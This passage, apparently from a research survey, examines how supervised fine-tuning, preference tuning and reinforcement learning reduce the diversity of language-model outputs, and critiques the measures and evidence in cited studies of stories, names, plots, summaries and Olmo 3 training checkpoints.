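Schaeffer and colleagues show that such a score can rise much more than the measured number of ideas. They asked 15 models for metaphors and measured effective rank, which is closely related to the Vendi Score. When the prompt told the models to write as a poet known for startling imagery, effective rank across all the answers rose from 43.7 to 120.2. The effective number of ideas, calculated from labels that a language model assigned, rose only from 3.34 to 3.99, and the change wasn't statistically significant. The labels are also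 uncertain, because the labeling model could not classify 20% of the ordinary answers and about 40% of the answers to the strongest rewordings of the prompt. The new prompt may have produced subtler ideas that the labels missed, or just more varied wording.

*Cousins Of The Vendi Score* (2023) generalizes the Vendi score with a setting q, which controls how much rare items count. The original score has q = 1. Values between 0.1 and 0.5 give rare items more weight, and an infinite q responds most to duplicates. Reporting the score at both a low and a high q would help distinguish a model that has lost its rare subjects from one that writes about one subject too often.

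### Separating subject from style

Embedding models learn from whole texts, so embeddings reflect style as well as meaning. In experiments with French literary texts, *Embedding Style Beyond Topics* (2025) held the topic constant and found that style alone changed how widely the embeddings spread. *Focus On Facts* (2026) makes the same point about current embedding models and proposes new ones that ignore style. This matters for tuned models because their style is recognizable. If every answer opens with the same kind of sentence and ends with the same kind of list, the embeddings move closer together even when the ideas are as varied as before.

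One check is to use two embedding models, one trained to capture meaning and one trained to capture style. *emb-diversity* (2026) does this for about 800 essays by humans and 800 by language models on the same topics.

| Measure | Human essays | Model essays |
|---|---|---|
| Vendi Score, meaning | 89.0 | 83.8 |
| Average distance, meaning | 0.825 | 0.824 |
| Vendi Score, style | 3.3 | 1.57 |
| Average distance, style | 0.348 | 0.089 |

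The model essays were much more uniform in style but almost as varied in meaning. Both sets covered the same topics, though, which probably account for most of the variety in meaning. Fifty essays on a single topic might have shown a larger difference. The result can also depend on the embedding model. *Measuring Data Diversity with Embeddings* (2026), which tests 21 diversity measures, reports that most but not all findings held with other meaning-based embeddings.

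Another check is to remove style before computing the embeddings, by having a language model reduce every text to a neutral summary of fixed length and format. Suppose the average similarity is 0.60 for the base model's texts and 0.75 for the tuned model's, but 0.62 and 0.66 for their summaries. The gap shrinks from 0.15 to 0.04, so most of the original gap probably came from style.

Summaries can also erase real differences, such as an unusual setting omitted as a minor detail, so the procedure is worth testing on texts whose relation is known. Summaries of one story retold in five styles should be nearly identical, while summaries of five different stories told in one style should remain far apart.

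### Names, places and professions

An inventory avoids embeddings by listing specific items and counting how many texts contain them. Hamilton and Mimno collected 20,000 stories by giving four tuned models five versions of the request "Write a story", 1,000 times each. They used a language model to extract the characters' first names, the settings and the professions. They then kept the words that at least half of the models used and looked for a cutoff between the most common words and the rest.

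This left 11 words, and 88.3% of the stories contained at least one of them. "Lighthouse" appeared in 51.2% of the stories, "keeper" in 48.1% and "Elias" in 26.5%. The other eight were "Mara", "Elara", "baker", "mayor", "clockmaker", "fisherman", "librarian" and "conductor". "Elias" occurred 2,428 times per million words, about 900 times its rate of 2.7 per million in a corpus of contemporary novels.

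The comparison with novels exaggerates the difference somewhat, because the models all answered a single bare request while each novelist had their own project. Nobody knows what 20,000 people would write if given the same request. But this mismatch can hardly explain the whole difference, since "Elias" appeared in only 50 of 272,600 human stories from Reddit, which were written in response to many different prompts.

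The models share settings more than names, as their rates per million words show.

| Word | Claude Haiku 4.5 | Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | GPT-5.4 Mini | Olmo 3 7B Think |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Elias | 9 | 10,752 | 899 | 893 |
| Mara | 48 | 0.5 | 10,718 | 85 |
| Elara | 3 | 153 | 110 | 6,626 |
| lighthouse | 9,012 | 3,868 | 1,328 | 1,959 |

Every model used "lighthouse" hundreds of times as often as novelists do, but each of the three names appeared mainly in one model's stories. Claude Haiku 4.5 rarely used any of the three names, but titled 56% of its stories "The Lighthouse Keeper's Secret". A user who switched models would probably get stories with a differently named hero but a similar setting.

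*Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* (Mozo Quesada, Gálvez Rojas and López Valverde, 2026) counted names in 44,782 stories by 20 models in English, Spanish, French and German. The request was less open because each story had to include five given objects or images. Even so, a model's most common name accounted for more than a fifth of its named characters on average, and the chance that two characters shared a name was 7.3%. In the French stories, 16.6% of the characters were called Leo, compared with 0.7% of births in the French name register.

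A fixed list of names can miss new repetition. In one experiment, banning each model's 20 most common names almost eliminated them, but new favorites replaced them. Gemma 3 27B, for example, began to use "Hemlock". A count based on the old list would have made the problem look nearly solved, so researchers should build a new list for each set of texts they compare.

### Searching the training data for Elias

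Because the Allen Institute for AI publishes Olmo 3's training data, Hamilton and Mimno could look for the source of the 11 words. The words were rare in the pretraining data, even in its fiction. "Elias" occurred 4.0 times per million words there, close to its rate in novels. The words were more common in the stories used for tuning, especially in the later stages. Where the data pairs a preferred answer with a rejected one, the counts include only the preferred answer.

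| Stage | Stories in the data | Stories with any of the 11 words | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 68,674 | 2,092 | 3.0% |
| DPO | 6,876 | 548 | 8.0% |
| Reinforcement learning | 3,408 | 370 | 10.9% |

Stories with one of these words make up a larger share of the DPO data than of the SFT data, which points toward preference data as a cause. Because DPO trains on contrasting pairs, a small number of examples could also have a large effect.

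But "Elara" still appeared about 60 times as often in Olmo's output as in the tuning stories, and "lighthouse" about 190 times as often. Hamilton and Mimno conclude that frequency in the data can't explain why Olmo overuses these words. They suggest that tuning may steer models away from copyrighted characters and adult content, which are common in the tuning stories, and toward the safest stories that remain. They did not test this.

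Mozo Quesada and colleagues describe the search as an end-to-end attribution of the habit to its source documents, which is a stronger claim than the evidence supports. Most of the stories with these words are in the SFT data, even though their share is lower there. The rejected answers might contain the words as often as the preferred ones, in which case there would be no reason to expect DPO to make them more common. Other models also seem to have written many of the tuning examples, so the stories may reflect a habit those models already had. It would be more convincing to sample stories from the checkpoints before and after DPO, then repeat DPO without the lighthouse stories.

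### Repeated answers to open-ended requests

People ask language models for more than stories. Among 37,426 real requests to GPT-4, Jiang and colleagues identified 26,070 that had no single right answer. Of these, 58.0% asked for creative content and 15.2% for brainstorming or ideas. A request could belong to more than one category.

For 100 of the requests, they collected 50 answers from each of 25 models at temperature 1 and top-p 0.9. In 79% of the sets of 50, the average similarity was above 0.8. Schaeffer and colleagues measured an average of 0.805 for newer models' metaphors on twelve topics, so this kind of repetition persists. The meaning of that average is less clear, because different ideas already reach about 0.7.

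Jiang and colleagues also pooled all 1,250 answers to each request and found the 50 that were most alike. These came from about eight models on average. All 50 would come from one model if each model had its own distinct way of answering, and from about 22 models, as in a random sample, if the models were interchangeable. The average of eight is closer to the first case, though still far more than one.

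Human answers that would put these figures in context are becoming hard to collect. Schaeffer and colleagues ran a small pilot with paid online participants but dropped it because they suspected that language models had written most of the answers.

Jiang and colleagues then tested whether automated judges give similar scores to answers that people consider equally good. They collected 25 human ratings for each of 750 answers and 25 human choices for each of 500 pairs, and compared these with scores from 56 language models, six reward models and four language models prompted to act as judges. The automated scores followed the average human rating less closely when the answers had similar human ratings, and when the raters disagreed. If reward models rank some answers above others that people like just as much, preference tuning could favor those answers for no good reason.

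Some of this drop would occur with any imperfect judge. Suppose a judge's score is the true quality plus random error, and quality and error each have a standard deviation of 1. The correlation between score and quality is then 0.71. If the answers vary only half as much in quality, the correlation falls to 0.45, even though the judge's errors are no larger. To show a weakness specific to automated judges, researchers could split the human raters into two groups and check how well one group's ratings predict the other's on the same answers.

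*What and Whose Knowledge?* (2025) compares the factual claims that models make in answers on 155 topics, including topics specific to 12 countries. The variety of these claims has generally increased over time. Convergence in metaphors and story settings therefore doesn't imply that models' factual content is narrowing too.

### Plots and narrative structure

Two stories can have the same plot without sharing names or phrases. In a short story by Kafka, a man asks a policeman for directions, and the policeman tells him to give up. Xu, Jojic and colleagues (2025), in *Echoes in AI*, had GPT-4 continue the story 100 times from the man's question. In 50 of the continuations, the policeman said to take the second left, and in 18 he said to take the second right. None resembled Kafka's ending.

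To measure this kind of repetition, Xu and colleagues cut a story off at successive points and had a model write 20 continuations from each. GPT-4 then checked whether each continuation contained an event like the one in a given later segment of the original. If p is the share of continuations that did, the segment's score is the average of −ln p over the cutoff points, with more weight on early ones. A high score means that the model rarely came up with the event. In a small test on 20 pairs of plots, GPT-4's checks had a correlation of 0.85 with human judgments of whether the plots matched, compared with 0.50 for embedding similarity.

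Xu and colleagues applied the score to 50 story prompts from Reddit and 50 summaries of television episodes. Human stories scored much higher than those by GPT-4 and the tuned Llama 3 70B. GPT-4's continuations repeated events from Llama's stories almost as often as Llama's own continuations did, so the two models seem to share many plot ideas.

The size of the gap is harder to interpret because the averages depend heavily on how many events no continuation repeated. When one continuation in 20 repeats an event, −ln p is 3.0. If none does, p is zero, which has no logarithm. The highest scores shown in the paper are 13.82, or −ln(0.000001), so it seems to use a rate of one in a million in place of zero. The score also measures how unlikely human plots are for a model, which is displacement. Comparing the variety of human and model plots directly would require 20 human continuations of each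 story as well.

In *StoryScope*, Russell, Rajendhran and colleagues (2026) compared the spread of human and model stories more directly. They took 10,272 published short stories, had a model infer a writing prompt from each, and gave the prompts to five tuned models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4. Together, the original and generated stories numbered 61,608. The researchers reduced each story in a small sample to a template of characters, events, setting and so on, which removed most of the style. From these templates they derived 304 questions about narrative choices, and another model answered them for every story.

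The answers to the 257 questions that didn't concern style were enough to distinguish human stories from model stories with a macro-F1 score of 93.2% (an average of accuracy measures for the two classes). Narrators explained the theme outright in 77% of the models' stories, compared with 52% of human stories, and 79% of the models' stories had no subplot, compared with 57% of human stories. The human stories were also about a fifth further from their own average than a typical model's stories were from theirs. This is evidence that the models' stories are less diverse across prompts, though it compares thousands of authors with one model at a time.

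Style might still have influenced the result, because the model that answered the questions read the full stories rather than the templates. Russell and colleagues tested this by having Gemini rewrite clichés and overwrought passages in 278 of its own stories. The score fell only from 95.5% to 93.9%, so surface style probably explains little of the difference.

### Comparisons of base and tuned models

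None of these studies of stories, names, plots or open-ended requests compares a base model with its tuned version to measure the effect of tuning. The models that Mozo Quesada and colleagues call "base" are also tuned, and the term refers to versions that answer without reasoning first.

Springer, Advani and colleagues (2026) made that comparison in *Annotations Mitigate Post-Training Mode Collapse*, using four sizes of Qwen 2.5, from 0.5 to 72 billion parameters, and four of Llama 3, from 1 to 70 billion. Each model wrote stories that began "Once upon a time". A language model then gave every story a one-word label for each of eight attributes, including the main character's name, the location, the genre and the narrative structure. The researchers calculated the entropy of the labels for each attribute and averaged the eight results.

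The tuned models' stories were substantially less varied than the base models'. Variety increased with model size among base models but decreased among tuned models, so tuning is the likely cause of the difference. Asking a tuned model to brainstorm first, or to write several different stories in one reply, didn't make its stories as varied as a base model's.

The size of the effect is less certain because the models differed in prompt format as well as training. The base models received the opening words as text to continue, while the tuned models received a request. Springer and colleagues also note that many base outputs are poor or off topic. Repeating the analysis with only the coherent stories would show how much of the lost variety was usable.

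In *From Simulation to Enaction*, G. and Lindsey (2026) found that tuned models had largely settled on a topic before writing the first word of their answer to an open-ended prompt, whereas base models had not. When the researchers began a tuned model's answer with words about a different topic, its next-token probabilities became more spread out, as if the text had departed from a plan. This may help explain why randomness in later words can change a story's phrasing but leave its subject the same.

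## Finding the training stage at which variety is lost

Springer and colleagues found that tuned models write less varied stories than their base versions, but comparing only those two models can't show which stage of tuning is responsible. A researcher with saved checkpoints can give them all the same prompts, score the answers in the same way, and subtract each checkpoint's score from the previous one's. The table shows the results for stories from the reasoning line of Olmo 3. Karouzos and colleagues measured the scores, which are average distances between the embeddings of 16 answers to each prompt.

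| Checkpoint | Semantic diversity | Change, as a share of the base score |
|---|---|---|
| Base | 0.540 | |
| After SFT | 0.240 | −56% |
| After DPO | 0.205 | −6% |
| After reinforcement learning | 0.199 | −1% |

The finished model keeps 37% of the base model's diversity. Dividing every change by the base score lets the changes be added together, but it makes late stages look milder because less variety is left for them to remove. DPO removed 6% of the base model's diversity, which was 15% of what remained after SFT. The subtraction also measures DPO's effect only on a model that had already gone through this SFT, and DPO might have removed much more if the developers had applied it directly to the base model.

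### Summaries before and after RLHF

Kirk and colleagues made the first controlled comparison of this kind. They tuned the 7-billion-parameter version of Meta's first LLaMA model on about 120,000 Reddit posts with summaries. They then trained a reward model on about 64,000 human choices between summaries and used it for RLHF. The large drop in within-prompt diversity appeared in wording and embedding distance, but not in a third score, which uses a classifier to judge whether sentences from different answers imply or contradict each other. Five sizes of OPT, an older model family, showed the same trends.

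Another test, best-of-16 sampling, helps separate the effect of the reward model from that of reinforcement learning. It draws 16 summaries of each post from the SFT model and keeps the one the reward model scores highest, with no further training. The summaries chosen this way for different posts were at least as varied in wording and meaning as ordinary SFT summaries, while RLHF summaries were slightly less varied. So the reward model's scoring can't fully explain the loss of variety across prompts, and reinforcement learning itself must have contributed.

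Kirk and colleagues also found that a stronger KL penalty reduced both quality and within-prompt diversity, even though it should keep the model closer to the more varied SFT model.

Kirk and colleagues suspect that they saw no clear effect of RLHF on general instructions because their scores suit short texts better than long answers, and they note that RLHF also made the answers longer. The training data may be another reason. The SFT model for this task was trained on answers by OpenAI's text-davinci-003, whereas the summarization model was trained on summaries of Reddit posts. If imitating a single model had already narrowed the answers, RLHF would have had less variety to remove. Kirk and colleagues didn't score the base model, so their results can't show how much variety SFT removed in either task.

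### Three lines of training from one base model

The Olmo 3 checkpoints fill that gap. Karouzos and colleagues followed three lines of training from the same 7-billion-parameter base:

- The reasoning line (Think) went through SFT on about 2.3 million examples written by two models, QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1. DPO on about 200,000 pairs and reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards followed.
- The direct-answer line (Instruct) started from the Think SFT checkpoint. Its own SFT used about 2.2 million examples from more sources, including several GPT models, with the reasoning removed. It then went through DPO on about 260,000 pairs and the same kind of reinforcement learning.
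- The six RL-Zero models went straight from the base to reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards.

The 15 tasks ranged from news summaries to stories, with 164 to 817 prompts each. Karouzos and colleagues measured variety in wording with EAD, in meaning with embedding distance, and in logic with the same kind of classifier that Kirk and colleagues used. They also calculated the Vendi Score, but from the same embeddings, so its agreement with embedding distance isn't independent evidence. The table shows the average changes in embedding distance, as percentages of the base score.

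| Line | SFT | DPO | Reinforcement learning | Kept at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38 |
| Instruct | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34 |
| RL-Zero | | | −7 | 93 |

DPO removed about a tenth of the remaining variety in the Think line, but more than a third in the Instruct line. Karouzos and colleagues explain that the Think model's answers were already so alike when DPO began that there was little variety left to remove.

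The −38 for Instruct combines two rounds of SFT. The first removed 62 points and the second restored 24. DPO then removed 23, almost all of what the second round had restored. Karouzos and colleagues credit the recovery to the wider range of sources, though they note that it may partly reflect the dynamics of retraining a narrow model. Running the Instruct SFT directly on the base model would separate the two explanations, but nobody has done this.

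The 93% for RL-Zero is not strong evidence that reinforcement learning preserves variety, because these models changed much less than the finished Think and Instruct models. A language model acting as judge preferred the RL-Zero models' stories to the base model's about half the time, compared with 97% for the Think and Instruct models. On school mathematics problems, RL-Zero models answered 50% to 61% correctly on the first try, compared with 56% for the base model and 93% for the Think model. A method that barely changes a model's stories will also preserve their variety. The rewards came from programs that check answers, so the result may not apply to reinforcement learning from human preferences.

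Karouzos and colleagues suggest that more specific rewards reduce diversity more. Their model trained with rewards for following instructions kept 99% of the base model's diversity on average, while one trained with rewards for working code kept 88%. The 99% depends heavily on one code task, where the instruction-following model's diversity score was twice the base model's. Over the other 14 tasks it kept about 93%. A second code model, trained for more steps, was more varied than the first on all eight tasks outside reasoning and code. The effect of reward type is therefore hard to separate from other differences between training runs.

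### Results by type of prompt

The averages hide large differences among tasks. The table gives ten of the 15, again as percentages of the base model's embedding distance.

| Type of prompt | Think, SFT | Think, kept | Instruct, SFT | Instruct, DPO | Instruct, kept | RL-Zero, kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries of news articles | −70 | 33 | −20 | −53 | 26 | 71 |
| Summaries of Reddit posts | −53 | 46 | −24 | −19 | 59 | 93 |
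| School mathematics | −64 | 30 | −39 | +21 | 45 | 95 |
| Short programs | −73 | 28 | −73 | −4 | 23 | 105 |
| Predicting a program's output | −60 | 38 | −9 | −63 | 26 | 103 |
| Questions about misconceptions | −66 | 21 | −8 | −48 | 33 | 99 |
| General instructions | −56 | 46 | −47 | −15 | 35 | 76 |
| Requests from chatbot users | −52 | 52 | −61 | −2 | 35 | 89 |
| Contested topics | −75 | 22 | −65 | −11 | 22 | 95 |
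| Stories | −56 | 37 | −49 | −9 | 37 | 100 |

Karouzos and colleagues' description of the Instruct line as losing its variety at DPO holds for six tasks, including news summaries and questions about misconceptions. For stories, contested topics and general requests, where a shortage of ideas matters most, SFT accounts for most of the loss in both lines. On these prompts, the Instruct model was already far less varied than the base model after SFT, and DPO caused a much smaller drop.

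Where DPO did remove a lot of variety, some of what it removed was probably low-quality output. The judge preferred the Instruct model's news summaries to the reference summaries only 20% of the time after SFT, but 95% of the time after DPO.

An average over tasks can also understate a loss, as it does for school mathematics. On that task, DPO raised the Instruct model's diversity by 21 points, and reinforcement learning then lowered it by 37, the largest loss at any stage other than SFT and DPO. Averaged over all tasks, the same reinforcement learning lowered diversity by only 5 points.

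Stories became more varied in wording, with EAD rising from 0.23 in the base model to 0.80 in the finished Think model, but more alike in meaning, with the Vendi Score falling from 6.9 to 2.6. The rise in EAD may be partly due to the base model repeating itself in loops. EAD counts a repeated phrase the same whether it recurs within one story or across several, so a model that loops scores low even if its 16 stories are very different. The base model's EAD rose to 0.36 at the higher temperature recommended for it, which fits this explanation because loops are more common at low temperatures. On school mathematics, wording became less varied, with EAD falling from 0.45 to 0.32 in the Think line.

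On contested topics, the finished Think model's answers still contradicted one another, even though their embeddings had moved close together. Its logic score was 1.04, compared with 1.09 for the base model and 0.95 for the finished Instruct model. A score above 1 means that the classifier found more contradiction than implication between answers. Karouzos and colleagues couldn't tell whether the model was expressing different opinions or was merely inconsistent. The classifier also compares sentences in the same position in each answer, so making the same points in a different order could affect the score.

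### Switching off the reasoning

The Think model reasons before it answers, which could itself lead every attempt to the same conclusion. To test this, Karouzos and colleagues started the model's reply with an empty block of reasoning, so it had to answer at once. They conclude that removing the reasoning did not restore diversity, so the loss is in the model's weights. Their scores support this conclusion for most tasks, but not for summaries.

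| Type of prompt | Base | Think, with reasoning | Think, without reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries of Reddit posts | 0.353 | 0.161 | 0.323 |
| Summaries of news articles | 0.279 | 0.091 | 0.220 |
| One-sentence news summaries | 0.451 | 0.092 | 0.167 |
| Stories | 0.540 | 0.199 | 0.245 |
| Contested topics | 0.408 | 0.091 | 0.102 |
| School mathematics | 0.172 | 0.051 | 0.052 |

When the model answered without reasoning, Reddit summaries regained more than four fifths of their lost diversity and news summaries about two thirds. But their quality fell. The judge preferred 50% of the news summaries to the references, down from 98%, and 13% of the Reddit summaries, down from 38%. The model had rarely practised answering without reasoning, so much of the regained variety may come from summaries being bad in different ways. Answers on contested topics and school mathematics stayed as uniform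 as before, so the conclusion about the weights is well supported for those tasks.

The test concerns only final answers, and a model could still reach the same answer by many routes.

### Removed errors and narrower correct answers

Wrong answers add to a diversity score, because there are usually more ways to be wrong than right. For six tasks with checkable answers, Karouzos and colleagues therefore calculated embedding distance twice, once over all 16 answers and once over the correct ones. The share of the loss that remains among correct answers is

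(base, correct − tuned, correct) / (base, all − tuned, all)

For the finished Instruct model on school mathematics, this is (0.135 − 0.074) / (0.172 − 0.078) = 65%. The other 35% disappears when the wrong answers are left out.

| Task | Base, all | Tuned, all | Base, correct | Tuned, correct | Loss remaining among correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| School mathematics | 0.172 | 0.078 | 0.135 | 0.074 | 65% |
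| Competition algebra | 0.146 | 0.057 | 0.119 | 0.057 | 70% |
| Competition geometry | 0.198 | 0.101 | 0.145 | 0.087 | 60% |
| Checkable instructions (IFEval) | 0.349 | 0.154 | 0.333 | 0.155 | 91% |
| Short programs (HumanEval) | 0.411 | 0.093 | 0.123 | 0.091 | 10% |
| Short programs (MBPP) | 0.291 | 0.069 | 0.196 | 0.058 | 62% |

Karouzos and colleagues' summary figures are close to these or somewhat lower: 57% to 64% for mathematics, 83% for IFEval and less than 10% for HumanEval. Their summary gives 38% for MBPP, but their detailed scores imply 62% for the Instruct model and 65% for the Think model, so the 38% may be the share due to errors.

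Results on the two programming tasks differ partly because the base model solved at most 18% of the HumanEval problems, and nearly all its variety there came from programs that failed. A comparison of program structure is consistent with this. On HumanEval, correct programs from the base and Instruct models were equally varied (0.59 for both, where 1 means no shared structure). On MBPP, the score fell from 0.93 for the base model to 0.69 for the Instruct model.

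These shares can be biased because the base model's correct answers come mostly from easier problems, while the tuned model also solves harder ones. If easy problems have one obvious solution, the base model's correct answers will look less varied than they would on the full set, and the calculation will understate the narrowing. *Selecting Diverse SFT Traces Improves Post-RL Generalization* (2026) avoids this problem when comparing two models. It uses only questions that both models answered correctly at least twice, cuts the answers to the same length, and weights every question equally. The same procedure would work for a base model and its tuned checkpoints.

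Losing variety among correct answers makes voting less useful. Voting is a common way to improve accuracy by sampling several answers and taking the most frequent one, and it works better when the attempts differ. On competition algebra, one RL-Zero model and the Think model without reasoning were both right about 49% of the time on the first try. The RL-Zero model's correct answers were twice as varied, and voting over 16 answers raised its accuracy by 15 percentage points, compared with 7 for the Think model.

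Stories and opinions have no correct answers to separate out, so this method can't show how much of their lost variety was worthless. The Olmo results come from one model family at one size and cover only within-prompt diversity. The shared temperature of 0.6 also slightly lowers the base scores.

### Six training methods and four kinds of data

Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026), in *An Empirical Study on Preference Tuning Generalization and Diversity Under Domain Shift*, varied the data and the method separately. They tuned the base version of Llama 3.1 8B to summarize and then measured how varied its summaries of 500 news articles were, with 16 summaries of each at temperature 1. They compared SFT alone with SFT followed by one of five preference-tuning methods, DPO and four others:

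- PPO is the reinforcement learning algorithm most often associated with RLHF.
- GRPO is a newer algorithm that scores each answer against the average of a group of answers to the same prompt.
- KTO replaces DPO's pairs with separate answers marked good or bad.
- ORPO adds a preference term to the SFT objective.

The table shows the average embedding distance. In the first three rows, the preference data are human choices between summaries of Reddit posts. In the last row, a larger tuned model, Llama 3.3 70B, wrote the summaries for SFT, and in the preference data its summaries are labeled as better than the original ones.

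| SFT data | SFT only | PPO | GRPO | DPO | KTO | ORPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reddit summaries | 0.46 | 0.21 | 0.35 | 0.24 | 0.41 | 0.32 |
| Reddit and news summaries | 0.31 | 0.25 | 0.30 | 0.21 | 0.31 | 0.31 |
| News summaries | 0.30 | 0.31 | 0.31 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| News summaries by a larger model | 0.07 | 0.22 | 0.25 | 0.07 | 0.07 | 0.08 |

The choice of SFT data made the largest difference. The SFT score ranged from 0.46 to 0.07 depending on the data, a wider range than the methods produced in any row. Part of the 0.46 probably reflects poor summaries, because that model was trained only on Reddit posts and had to summarize news. A judge preferred its summaries to the references 36% of the time. But the model trained on news summaries from the original dataset scored 0.30, and replacing those summaries with a larger model's cut the score by three quarters.

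The smaller model picked up the larger model's habits. After SFT and DPO on the larger model's summaries, it used a stock sequence beginning with "The article discusses" in about 10% of its own. The rate was 10.5% for the larger model, but only about 0.2% for human summaries and for a model trained on Reddit data. Summaries of articles about food trends, a Greek island and football technology all followed the same outline, so the uniformity extended across prompts.

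Preference tuning seems to have narrowed the summaries more when it changed the model more. After SFT on Reddit data, DPO raised the rate at which the judge preferred the model's news summaries from 36% to 58%, and diversity fell from 0.46 to 0.24. After SFT on both kinds of data, the rate rose from 57% to 69% and diversity fell from 0.31 to 0.21. After SFT on news alone, the rate rose by only two points and diversity did not change. The unchanged scores in the third row are therefore weak evidence that DPO is harmless.

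Diversity also depends on the tuning method. After SFT on Reddit data, GRPO, DPO and PPO all reached win rates of 58% to 60% on news, but their diversity scores were 0.35 for GRPO, 0.24 for DPO and 0.21 for PPO. In the last row, PPO and GRPO produced much more varied summaries than SFT alone. The paper suggests that these two methods make the smaller model less likely to copy the larger model's templates because they train it on its own samples.

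The diversity scores cover only one model and one task. They don't include the untuned base model, so they can show how preference tuning compares with SFT but not how much variety SFT itself removed.

### Why earlier studies blamed different stages

According to Karouzos and colleagues, Peeperkorn and colleagues earlier found that variety in story generation dropped most steeply at DPO, while *Attributing Mode Collapse in the fine-tuning of Large Language Models* attributed the loss on creative tasks to the reward step. *Assessing Diversity Collapse in Reasoning* points to SFT instead. On reasoning problems, SFT raised the chance that a single answer is correct but lowered the chance that at least one of several is, and later reinforcement learning did not reverse this.

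These findings can be consistent. In the Olmo 3 checkpoints, the stage with the largest loss of variety depends on the task and on the data used in earlier stages. Preference tuning has more variety to remove when the SFT model is varied, so a study that starts from a narrow SFT model will tend to find that preference tuning did little.

The amount of SFT also affects how much variety is lost. *When RL Fails after SFT* (2026) compares three checkpoints with increasing amounts of SFT on mathematics. The entropy of their next-token probabilities fell from 0.281 to 0.184 and then to 0.024, while accuracy on the first try rose from 9.7% to 15.2% and then to 15.8%. Allowing several tries raised accuracy by a further 13.7 points for the first checkpoint, 15.3 for the second and 11.2 for the third. A moderate amount of SFT lowered token entropy without reducing the benefit of repeated sampling,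 but the longest training reduced both. Two studies could therefore disagree about the effect of SFT because one trained for longer.

### Is "preference tuning" the right name for the cause?

Preference tuning can reduce variety. Kirk and colleagues found this with RLHF, and the domain-shift experiments showed the same effect with a newer model and several other methods. But both took their human preference data from the same dataset, in which people chose between summaries of Reddit posts. We know much less about how tuning on human preferences affects variety in stories or advice.

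"Post-training", which covers every stage after the base model, is a more accurate name than "preference tuning" for the cause of the total loss of variety in finished models. In Olmo 3, SFT accounts for most of the lost variety on open-ended prompts, and the later stages involve little human preference. Olmo's DPO data rely heavily on examples that pair a stronger model's answer with a weaker model's, and its reinforcement learning uses verifiable rewards.

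A small average loss of variety at the preference stage doesn't rule out large effects on particular habits. For example, Kou and colleagues found that models adapted less to informal English after DPO, a change that an average embedding distance could easily miss.

SFT may also pass on the effects of another model's preference tuning. Olmo's Instruct line was trained partly on answers from GPT-4, which OpenAI had tuned with RLHF. If that tuning had already made GPT-4's answers uniform, a stage-by-stage comparison of Olmo would show the loss at SFT, even though it began with GPT-4's preference tuning. To test this, researchers could train separate copies of one base model on answers to the same prompts from humans, from a second model before its preference tuning, and from that second model after it.

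## Judging how much of the lost variety was worth keeping

We can know which stage of training reduces variety without knowing whether the reduction is bad. Base models ramble, make mistakes and go off topic, which raises their diversity scores. A tuned model that stops doing these things will look less varied but be more useful. On tasks with checkable answers, Karouzos and colleagues left out the errors and found that much of Olmo 3's loss of variety remained. Opinions, advice and stories are harder to judge, because somebody has to decide which answers were worth having.

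### Several views in one answer

Lake and colleagues argue that tuning loses little useful information. In their view, a tuned model drops unhelpful text and combines the points that a base model spreads over several short answers into one long answer. They tested this on the Llama 2 models and questions from their URIAL comparison: 50 open-ended questions and 434 contested questions that allow either a yes or a no.

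On the open-ended questions, GPT-4 rated from 1 to 5 how fully the tuned model's answer covered the information in each of five answers from the base model. It also rated how helpful each base answer was. The tuned answer covered most of the information in the helpful base answers, and the ones it covered poorly mostly got low helpfulness ratings.

On the contested questions, GPT-4 sorted the answers into "yes", "no", "both" and "other". Most base answers took one side, while most tuned answers presented both. Lake and colleagues describe this as a shift from distributional pluralism, where different answers express different views, to Overton pluralism, where a single answer covers the range of reasonable views. Within-prompt diversity reflects only the first kind. If a base model answers "yes" three times and "no" twice, and the tuned model gives both sides all five times, the effective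 number of stances (Shannon) falls from 1.96 to 1, even though each reader sees more views.

This is a good reason not to treat every fall in within-prompt diversity as a loss of ideas. But the coverage test is weaker than it looks, because GPT-4 rated the helpfulness of the whole base answer rather than just the missing part. A clumsy answer with one good idea would get a low rating, so losing that idea would look harmless.

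Tuned answers also can't be alike only because they gather views into a longer answer. GPT-3.5 Turbo's answers to the contested questions averaged 98 words, compared with 412 for the tuned Llama model, yet they overlapped more (0.45 versus 0.36). The comparison with the base model would be fairer if it counted the distinct points in equal amounts of text, because five base answers of 37 words each have less than half as many words as one tuned Llama answer.

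An answer that covers every view still puts one first and gives some more space than others. If every reply about banning cars from cities starts with air quality and gives disabled drivers one line at the end, all readers see the same ranking of the views. Labels such as "both" don't record this. A researcher could record which view comes first and what share of the words each view gets, then measure how much these vary across answers.

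Presenting both sides isn't always an improvement. One of the contested questions, for example, is whether there were dinosaurs on Noah's Ark. *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026) therefore calls for sets of views that are both broad and grounded, where "grounded" means that people hold the views or consider them defensible. Lake and colleagues took their set of views from the base model, so they couldn't detect a view that the base and tuned models both left out.

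Newer tests use human views instead. *Where Models Converge and Humans Diverge* (2026) describes PluralEval, which extracts opinions from real online discussions, groups similar ones, and uses a model to decide which groups of opinions an answer expresses. The result still depends on whose discussions the researchers collect. *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* recommends checking automated judges against people's judgments, especially on views that may be unfamiliar to the automated judge.

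### Counting only good answers

In *Evaluating the Diversity and Quality of LLM Generated Content*, Shypula, Li and colleagues (2025) propose a score called effective semantic diversity, which gives no credit for variety among bad answers. They apply it to programs and stories written by base and tuned models from the Llama 2 and Llama 3.1 families.

For programs, they wrote 108 tasks. Each task describes an input, such as a list of groups of four numbers, and the model can write any function that processes it. Each model wrote 32 programs per task. A program is valid if it runs without errors and returns a value on every test input. Two valid programs count as the same if they return the same outputs, even if their code looks different. The simplest version of the score is the number of different valid programs divided by 32.

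Suppose only 8 of a base model's 32 programs work, but all 8 do different things. Its score is 8 / 32 = 0.25. If 28 of the tuned model's 32 programs work and they do 14 different things, its score is 14 / 32 ≈ 0.44. The tuned model repeats itself much more but still gives the user more usable programs.

Stories have no such test, so GPT-4.1 mini rated the quality of each story and the similarity of each pair, both converted to a scale from 0 to 1. The score for a pair is

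quality of story 1 × quality of story 2 × (1 − similarity)

The table shows effect sizes (Cohen's d) for preference-tuned models compared with base and SFT models. A positive number means the preference-tuned models' outputs were more varied. The scores that don't account for quality are embedding distance for programs and 1 − similarity for stories.

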